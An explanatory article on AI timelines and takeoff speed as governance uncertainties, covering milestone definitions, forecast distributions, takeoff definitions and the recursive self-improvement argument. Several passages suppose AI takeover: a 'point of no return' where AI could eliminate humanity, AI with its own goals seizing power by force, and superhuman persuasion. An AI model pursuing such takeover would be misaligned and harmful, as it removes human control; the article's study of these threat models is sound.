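# The timing and speed of advanced AI as an uncertainty in governance

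## When advanced AI will arrive, how suddenly, and why planners ask

AI timelines and takeoff speed are two uncertainties in AI governance, the field that deals with the laws, institutions and company practices around AI. A timeline is a forecaster's set of probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually around the point where machines match people at most intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that takes. Some forecasters expect it to take decades, and others expect months. Timelines and takeoff speed both matter to governance because many plans make sense only for some dates and speeds.

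Setting up a specialist regulator for the most capable AI systems could easily take a government five years, since it must draft and pass a statute, recruit engineers away from better-paid jobs and write the first technical standards. If AI that rivals human experts is fifteen years away, those five years look well spent, because the staff would then have a decade to practise on weaker systems. If it is three years away, the regulator would open too late, and the government would have done better with a cruder, quicker measure, such as a reporting duty under an existing law. The speed of progress matters too, even if the regulator opens a year before such AI arrives. If progress is gradual, its inspectors can update the previous year's rules. If AI systems go from useful assistants to far beyond any expert in a few months, the rules will be out of date before the first round of inspections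 ends.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that some credible forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely, AI with roughly human-level general ability) within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, governments would have to do much of their institution-building far faster, or it would come too late. The RAND team treats this as a reason to hurry rather than give up. That is reasonable, but hurrying also has risks, because a government that rushes out a crude rule in 2027 may still be stuck with it in 2040.

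Training is how developers produce an AI model. They feed it enormous amounts of text, images and practice problems and adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve. Compute is the processing power and hardware needed to train and run a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and plot trends, although models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so that it can pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. AI research here means the work that makes models better: thinking up changes, coding them, running experiments on limited compute and judging the results.

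Much of the case for sudden progress starts from the fact that agents can do part of that research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement (RSI). When a company such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hands more of its coding and experimenting to its AI, the next model arrives sooner and takes over more of the work. Each cycle also leaves people less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor.

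### Two unknowns that change the plan

When advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve are separate questions. Someone can expect human-level AI in thirty years and far more capable machines a month later, or expect it next year and think further progress will take decades. But the answers can still be linked. In the simulations behind the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, about 17 per cent of runs showed AI research speeding itself up at least as steeply as in the group's earlier, more aggressive model. Among the runs in which AI fully automated coding as early as 2027, the share was 35 per cent. Part of that link exists because the modellers chose to correlate some of the inputs, but a link is plausible because AI that is good at speeding up AI research would bring advanced AI sooner and keep accelerating progress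 afterwards. Regulators are therefore more likely to see their rules go out of date quickly in the futures where they have least time to prepare.

Governance researchers call an unknown of this kind a strategic parameter, meaning a fact about the world whose value changes which plan is best. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, defines these parameters more fully as features of the world that "significantly determine the strategic nature of the advanced AI governance challenge". It lists timelines and the trajectory of progress as technical parameters, alongside the difficulty of making AI systems do what their makers intend. It lists who is likely to build the systems as a deployment parameter, and when intervention is likely to work as a governance parameter. The month in which a model will first pass a particular exam is also unknown, but it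 isn't a strategic parameter because hardly any plan depends on it.

Concern about the speed of AI progress predates the field of AI governance. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that, because clever people design machines, a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but his argument doesn't depend on that date. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more specific in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

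Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question closer to planning. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, devoted a chapter to how fast machines might go from human level to far above it. He argued that the speed affects who ends up with power, because a very fast takeoff makes it more likely that a single project gets so far ahead that no rival can catch up. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, have since described the book's perspective as most illuminating if takeoff is fast, so its usefulness to planners depends on how fast takeoff is.

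Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led a governance group at the same institute, and in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* he placed its work in a line of thinking that included Bostrom's book. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, made both unknowns part of a research programme. He asked when particular capabilities are likely to emerge and, as a distinct matter, whether they will come gradually in sequence or rapidly across the board. He put suddenness near the front for a practical reason: if most of the important capabilities arrive at the same moment, research into which one comes first is largely wasted. (Dafoe used the phrase "strategic parameters" more narrowly, for military facts that AI might alter, such as the security of nuclear retaliation.)

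Dafoe also introduced the field with a scenario that allows very little warning. A leading laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman ability in areas such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months, and Dafoe asks what everyone else should have ready. The median expert at the time saw about a 10 per cent chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, so he was asking people to prepare for something that most experts thought unlikely to come soon.

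### Time until what

Two people who both expect advanced AI in ten years may have different events in mind, and that difference can affect policy. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

The RAND study separates three stages. Capability existence begins when the first AI system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Operational deployment begins when people have built the ability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, employment, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

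Most of the milestones in use belong to the capability stage. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked most of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones that starts inside AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the first, the automated coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the later ones. The remaining milestones come from the essayist Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

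| Milestone | What has to be true | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Capability | Lifland and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Capability | Lifland and colleagues |
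| AGI, in Alexander's sense | AI is intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | Capability | Astral Codex Ten |
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability | Grace and colleagues |
| AI that does all white-collar work (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability | Lifland and colleagues |
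| Superintelligence | AI exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability | AI Futures Project |
| End of the diffusion gap | AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Deployment | Astral Codex Ten |
| Transformative AI, in Ord's sense | AI is capable enough to bring dramatic, civilisation-wide change | Mostly transformation | Forethought |
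| Point of no return | Humans have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | No fixed stage | Astral Codex Ten |

The AI Futures Project backs its definitions with tests that someone could in principle run. An automated coder, placed in an AI company of late 2025, would get as much coding done on its own as the company's human coders would without AI, while using 5 per cent of the company's compute. A superhuman AI researcher must meet that standard and, with another 1 per cent of the compute, choose and interpret experiments as well as a research staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best person. The forecasters call this skill research taste. A top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The compute limits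 matter because a company still needs its staff if an AI can do their work only by tying up most of the company's chips.

HLMI has two definitions in use. Grace and colleagues require machines to beat human workers at every task. An older survey definition, which Sarma and colleagues repeat, requires only that machines can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a much weaker requirement. Wording can also change the answer when the meaning hardly changes. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Those respondents put a 50 per cent chance on it by 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why they differ so much.

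Ord chooses his milestone by its effect on the world. He reasons that people mostly want their plans to pay off before that point, because later plans will probably be heavily disrupted. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals diverged from human ones, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These examples are not equally easy to observe, since statisticians can measure mass unemployment, but an AI might have the ability to take over for some time before anyone notices.

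The point of no return is also among the hardest milestones to put a date on. In Alexander's account, it could come when AI can eliminate humanity outright, or when AI controls so much of government and the economy that people can no longer coordinate to change course. He thinks the easiest path may be superhuman persuasion, which could come before AI is widely deployed or fully superintelligent. For a government, the point of no return is arguably the most important milestone, since it closes off every later decision.

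Which stage to watch depends on the job. A safety regulator has to be ready at the capability stage, because a dangerous ability can do harm before any product launch, whereas a labour ministry can respond to changes it sees in the economy. But the capability may first appear inside a company, which could have an automated coder for months before the government heard of it. Four researchers from the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 estimating how fast its AI was improving, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the public report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

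### Reading a timeline as a distribution

In June 2026 Alexander put the chance of AGI, as he defines it, at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. If "by" means by the end of the year, these figures give four equally likely outcomes: AGI arrives in the year and a half to the end of 2027, in the seven years after that, in the eleven years to the end of 2045, or later than that or never.

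The median of Alexander's forecast, 2034, is a poor summary of it. Spreading each quarter of the probability evenly over its years is crude but good enough here, and it gives about 17 per cent per year up to the end of 2027 and about 3.6 per cent per year from 2028 to 2034. On these numbers, AGI is several times more likely to arrive in a given month of 2027 than in a given month of 2034, which hardly anyone who heard "AGI in 2034" would guess.

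If work on the regulator begins in January 2027 and the office opens five years later, an official who knows only the median would expect to have more than two years to spare. On the same even spread, the chance that AGI arrives before the office opens is about 39 per cent, which is the 25 per cent up to the end of 2027 plus four-sevenths of the next 25. There is also a one in four chance that AGI will still not have arrived after the office has been open for fourteen years. An official could reasonably go ahead on those odds, but would probably need a stopgap for the early years and a way to rewrite the rules later.

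A forecaster's median also moves later as time passes without AGI, which can look like a change of mind even when the underlying forecast is the same. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and Alexander learns nothing else. He must drop the 25 per cent probability he had given to AGI by then and rescale the remaining 75 per cent to 100, which moves his median more than five years later, to about 2040. Ord worries about how the public will react, because most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the predicted event has not happened.

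Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, of when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the version Ord used, from earlier in 2026, the most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27 per cent. The median was 2030, and the 80 per cent interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord reads the forecast as giving a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later. An official who prepared only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would be wrong about two times in three. Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away.

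Quoting medians can make forecasters look closer together than they are. In August 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues each forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, a little over two years apart. But Kokotajlo was 90 per cent confident that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's date for the same confidence was October 2070. If it still hadn't arrived by 2035, Kokotajlo's forecast would have been badly wrong, but Lifland's would have allowed for the delay.

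Much of the public argument about AI timing comes from people describing different parts of a probability distribution. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said there was a reasonable chance of a world in which AI causes a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones called an overthrow by the following May an outlier view, and reported that even people who fear extreme risks from AI mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months. A claim that something has a reasonable chance of happening does not contradict a claim about what is most likely. Ord holds milder versions of both views. He thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, but that it will more probably take 10 to 20.

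Planners need a probability distribution for the speed of AI progress as well as for its arrival date. Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will take under a year to go from his AGI threshold to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields, a 50 per cent chance that it will take under four years, and a 75 per cent chance that it will take under ten. His median for the diffusion gap, the time from AGI until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs, is ten years. In most of the futures he imagines, then, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading. Adding his four-year median to his 2034 median for AGI does not give a reliable median of 2038 for superhuman AI, because the medians of skewed distributions do not generally add up and early arrival may go together with a fast takeoff.

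### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Many published timelines are conditional. Grace and colleagues told the researchers who answered the HLMI question to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. They gave no such instruction for full automation of labour, which is one possible explanation for the 69-year gap. When Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. They had only recently agreed on how to treat slowdowns. In the appendix to the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admit that their documentation had implied an allowance for slowdowns while some of them were explicitly assuming there would be none. They decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

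To turn such a forecast into the milestone's overall probability, a planner also needs the probability of a slowdown and the probability that the milestone arrives on time even if one occurs.

P(arrival by date) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival by date, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival by date, given a slowdown)

Suppose, for illustration, that the milestone has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no serious slowdown, and a 10 per cent chance if there is one. If the chance of a serious slowdown is 30 per cent, the overall chance of arrival in 2027 is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45 per cent. Including the risk of a slowdown therefore changes the forecast from likely to slightly less likely than not, even if nobody's view of the technology has changed.

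A government weighing a slowdown wants the conditional figure, because it describes what would happen if the government did nothing. Sarma and colleagues would like more forecasts in this form, with conditions that match the choices officials face over investment, strategy or diplomacy. A pension fund, which has no say in whether a slowdown happens, wants the overall probability. Comparing a conditional forecast with a prediction market is a mistake, because the market pays out on what actually happens, including any slowdown.

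The condition makes a forecast harder to score. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues also called for companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. If the companies did so and 2027 ended without a superhuman AI researcher, it would be unfair to count the forecast as wrong. But "substantial" has no agreed threshold, so a forecaster who missed a date could use almost any delay as an excuse. Forecasters could mostly solve this problem by stating in advance how many months of delay would void the forecast.

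## What counts as gradual and what counts as abrupt

Two forecasters can agree on a milestone and a date and still disagree about whether the takeoff will be "fast", because they define the word differently. A takeoff that lasts one year would be moderate by the definitions in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts months or years, so the same takeoff would be slow. It could well be fast by a test that Paul Christiano proposed in 2018.

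### Four properties of a takeoff

The phrase "fast takeoff" conflates four properties. Speed is the time between two stated milestones, such as human-level AI and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of progress. A discontinuity is a jump well above the previous trend. Concentration is how much one developer, rather than many, controls the most capable systems.

Speed matters to anyone with a fixed amount of work to do, such as setting up a regulator. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) adds that a faster takeoff leaves less time for warning shots (clear early evidence of danger) and for safety research on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet do catastrophic harm.

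Acceleration is a problem for anyone who bases a budget or timetable on last year's pace of progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which automating AI research compresses years of advances into months or less, and warns that capabilities could grow far beyond what society can keep up with. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also covers milder cases, in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress or the gains quickly fizzle out. A regulator could probably handle a one-off tripling of the pace by hiring more inspectors, but no fixed budget would keep up with a pace that kept doubling.

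CeSIA treats continuity as a measure of how surprising progress is, because a discontinuity comes without warning. If progress is continuous, developers can test a safeguard on today's model and have some confidence that it will work on the next one, which is only a little more capable. After a big jump, those test results may be of very little use.

Concentration affects who ends up with power, and whether a regulator has to deal with two companies or fifty. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, from a project that models disagreements about AI risk, links concentration to discontinuity because one project will presumably reach a jump before the others. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for lessons about AI in the history of technology, suggests in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate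 everyone else) arguably requires some large discontinuity.

Gradual progress does not seem enough to guarantee that power stays widely spread. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra considers a world in which a six-month lead in AI translates into a centuries-long lead in weapons technology. The leading country would probably be able to impose its will on the rest, and it could gain that lead through very fast progress without any sudden jump. And if the best systems need enormous upfront spending, only a few projects will be able to compete, however gradual the progress.

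The four properties also help clarify who disagrees with whom. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and a generic sceptic. Its discontinuity column leaves out any speed-up from AI improving itself.

| View | Intelligence explosion? | Discontinuity around human-level AI? | World economy afterwards | Many comparably powerful systems? |
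|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever-faster growth, with no significant doublings on the way | No |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Ever-faster growth, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Yes |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months | Yes |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles every few years, or more slowly | Yes |

Hanson's view is hard to classify as gradual or abrupt. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the terms in use, lists it as a "slow" takeoff, in quotation marks, because he denies that one project will race ahead of the rest. But he doesn't expect growth to be slow, and an economy that doubled every few months would overwhelm most of the institutions a planner might rely on.

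### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's ratio

Bostrom defines the speed of a takeoff by how long a machine takes to go from rough parity with a human adult to what he calls strong superintelligence, a level vastly beyond the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He chose these ranges based on what people could do in that time. A slow takeoff would let governments try one approach after another, but the outcome of a fast one would depend almost entirely on preparations already in place.

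The moderate range is too wide for most planning. It includes both a two-month takeoff and an eight-year one, and a government that needs five years to set up a regulator would be in time only for the eight-year one. The start and end of a takeoff are also hard to observe, because AI tends to surpass people in some skills long before others.

Christiano's test uses world economic output instead. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. (The same goes for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on.) A takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes a further possibility, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles in a single year.

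Even a "slow" takeoff, in which the economy doubles in four years, would be faster than anything in the economic record. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year. The quickest doubling of world output tabulated in Davidson's report took 15 years and ended in 1977. Growth during that period was a little under 5 per cent a year, about a quarter of the rate in a slow takeoff. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

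Christiano's "slow" describes how abruptly one pace of growth gives way to the next. Davidson expresses this as a ratio between successive doubling times. If doublings took 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. The highest ratio in his table since 1100 is 2.7, for the doubling that ended in 1870. In a check for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo found two apparent cases in which output doubled over some period without having first doubled within a period four times as long. Both were prehistoric, one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, and the other between 4000 and 3000 BC, though records for the earlier period are sparse. So there may be precedents for a change abrupt enough to count as fast by Christiano's test, but even in a slow takeoff, growth would be faster than ever before.

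A takeoff can pass Christiano's test for being slow without a long build-up that everyone can see. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. Four years before AI output catches up with human output, it is about 1 per cent as large. Over those four years total output slightly more than doubles, once ordinary human growth is included, and it doubles again in the following year, so the takeoff counts as slow. If human output is held flat for simplicity, total growth in the five years is roughly 2, 7, 20, 50 and 100 per cent. A finance ministry would see nothing unusual in the first year, even though the economy would be doubling by the fifth.

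If AI output quadruples every year instead, the takeoff is fast, because total output grows by only about two-thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling, even if human output grows by 3 per cent a year. The curve is just as smooth as before. Christiano's test therefore does not distinguish a sudden jump from rapid but continuous growth, and a "fast takeoff" in his sense may still follow a trend that planners can track.

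The blogger Raemon argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that policymakers will take the word "slow" to mean they have more time. Smooth progress could easily bring advanced AI sooner, because useful AI would help develop better AI throughout. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, where he says that gradual, continuous change can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest. He reports that Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

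### One index, three paths

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a more exact measure of a discontinuity, which is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same progress, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. It has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts reports only discontinuities of at least ten years.

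An imaginary capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year. On the steady path, it continues at that rate. On the accelerating path, the yearly gain doubles each year, from 10 points to 20 to 40 and so on. On the jump path, the index rises 40 points on the first day and then goes back to rising by 10 a year.

| Path | Start | End of year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
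|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Accelerating | 100 | 110 | 130 | 170 | 250 |
| Jump | 100, then 140 the next day | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |

The jump is a discontinuity of four years, since 40 points would have taken four years at the old rate. AI Impacts' cut-off would exclude it, along with a jump of about five years in computer chess in 2007. That cut-off makes sense for historians looking for dramatic breaks in technology, but a four-year jump could still seriously disrupt a regulator's plans.

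Suppose an institution needs three years to write new rules and bring them into force, and starts immediately. It plans for an index of 130, but on both the accelerating path and the jump path, the index is at 170 when its rules take effect. The accelerating path is continuous, but for this institution it is as abrupt as the jump.

An institution that waits for a sign of trouble does even worse under acceleration. At the end of the first year the index is at 110 on both the steady and the accelerating path, so the institution sees no reason to act in the annual figures. The extra gain first appears at the end of the second year. Rules begun then take effect at the end of the fifth year, when the index will be at 410 if the gains keep doubling. After a jump, the institution could start work the next day and have rules in effect when the index is at 170. But the jump is worse in one respect,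 because people would have 40 points' worth of new ability, for good or ill, before anyone had drafted a rule.

Whether progress looks abrupt also depends on how often it is measured. In annual figures, the accelerating path makes four years of progress in its third year, which looks like a three-year discontinuity if the expected trend is still 10 points a year. Monthly figures would show a curve bending upwards with hardly any jump. AI Impacts leaves the choice of trend to its researchers' judgement, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same data show a discontinuity.

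### Smooth for insiders, sudden for outsiders

Progress can be continuous inside a company but discontinuous in public, because the public sees only released models. Suppose the best public model has been gaining 10 points a year, and a company's internal models speed up to 40 points a year. The company releases nothing for a year and then releases its best model. Its engineers have watched the index climb by three or four points a month, but everyone else sees a single 40-point jump. By AI Impacts' method, this is a three-year discontinuity, because 10 of those points were due anyway and the other 30 equal three years of progress at the earlier public rate.

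If a government required companies to report their internal models' test results every month, officials would see the same smooth curve as the engineers instead of this kind of jump. Reporting would help much less with a jump that happens inside the company, because the engineers would have no warning either. A planner who expects continuous progress should therefore ask who will be able to observe it.

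Outsiders might feel that change was sudden even if they had seen all the test scores. Cotra measures takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, robots and materials would make in each calendar year. In the fast takeoff she describes, AI spends months improving itself while physical technology barely changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months or even days. AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly over the same period. She thinks progress in physical technology better shows how a takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies.

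### Smooth inputs and sudden usefulness

A steady improvement can also cross a threshold at which a system becomes useful. An AI agent might have a job with 50 steps, where one mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it finishes about one job in 200. At 95 per cent it finishes about one in 13, and at 99 per cent about three in five. Someone tracking accuracy per step would see a gain of nine points, while a customer would see a useless product become worth paying for.

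*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls the extreme version of abrupt progress "missing gears", after a machine that does nothing until its last part is in place. Its example is whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, where getting 99 per cent of the way would presumably give far less than 99 per cent of the ability. AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds often matter on broad measures, because a new product, such as an audio player, usually replaces something only slightly worse. That is a fair point about most software, but it is weaker for a dangerous ability that no earlier tool supplied. In that case, an official would do better to track accuracy on each step of a task, which rises before the full ability appears.

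### Sudden capability and gradual effects

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff, the time from AI having a significant effect on the world to its having a transformative one. Impact takeoff can be slower or faster than capability takeoff. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades, so that a sudden advance in capability has a gradual effect. Or they might prevent nearly all economic use until an AI with its own goals takes over by force, and the impact would then be far more sudden than the advance in capability that led to it.

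Physical limits also slow the economic effect, because work such as building a house takes materials and equipment as well as thought. In Davidson's model, unlimited AI thinking would raise world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stayed the same.

Economic output may be an unreliable warning sign. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that the point of no return could easily come before growth accelerates, because winning a political or military struggle may take less time than rebuilding the world's industries. He cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded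 and still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because he thought companies would develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies.

One episode of conquest can't settle that dispute, but waiting for the growth figures is risky for a safety regulator whichever side is right. To measure how quickly capability advances, Davidson mostly uses the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. This measure is closer to what a safety regulator needs, but he concedes that such quantities are mostly hard to measure directly.

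## The argument for abrupt progress from AI that improves AI

The best-known argument for a fast takeoff is that AI will take over the work of improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out a recent version of it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, are among the authors, as are Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The argument has four premises:

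1. AI becomes able to do nearly all the work of AI research.
2. A company can run huge numbers of copies of that AI.
3. More research effort produces better AI.
4. Improvements do not get harder to find so fast that they cancel out the extra effort.

If all four premises are true, better AI supplies more research effort, which produces better AI again, and each round takes less time than the one before. Good's 1965 argument left out the fourth premise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of economic models to show why that premise matters. Even if AI does all the research, progress fades when the effort needed for each new idea rises steeply enough.

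Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind a model. A company can use an improved model for further research almost immediately, but it can't use better chips until factories produce them. So the usual question is whether AI progress could speed up on its own while the stock of chips stays the same.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes observers who compare using AI for AI research to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers faster without causing explosive progress. Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. Engineers use computer chips to design better chips, for example. They think AI may differ because it can replace people in a growing share of the work, so that each advance speeds up more of the process.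 This difference depends on how much of the work AI takes over.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* was an early attempt to turn this argument into a forecast. His compute-centric model assumes that what an AI can do depends on the effective compute used to train it, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Halving the computing needed for a given result through a better algorithm therefore counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

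Davidson defines takeoff as the period between AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. The model's two main inputs are guesses about how much effective compute it would take to train each. If the second requires 10,000 times as much as the first and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. But an AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks can already help to design chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster during takeoff, which then lasts less than four years.

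In Davidson's model, developers cross the gap by spending more, using better chips and finding better algorithms. Later work has mostly examined whether better algorithms alone would be enough. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, then simulates only software progress while holding compute constant. Holding compute constant makes this a harder test of the feedback loop, because a company can't buy more chips when software progress slows.

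### Copies by the million

Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million automated researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

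The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as a current model. It also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity would be used this way, leaving none for customers. Neither assumption matters much, because even 1 per cent of the lowest figure is 20,000 researchers.

The quality of the copies matters far more than their number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that standard economic models let quantity make up for any lack of quality. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which is hard to believe. A company can make millions of copies, but this supports the argument for abrupt progress only if each copy is good enough to do the work.

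### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the useful work it does per unit of compute, and let C be all the research effort that people or machines have ever put into improving it. Assume that

A = C^r

The exponent r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of C. If r is 2, doubling the cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient.

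Once AI does all the research, the effort available each month grows in proportion to A, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many automated researchers when its software becomes twice as efficient. For A to double, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the workforce is also twice as large. The time needed therefore changes by

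2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5, this comes to about 0.79, so each doubling takes 21 per cent less time than the last. If r is 0.8, it comes to about 1.19, so each doubling takes 19 per cent longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings | Total for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
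| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 29 months | 148 months | No limit |
| 1.0 | The same | 6 months | 60 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 3 weeks | 26 months | 29 months |
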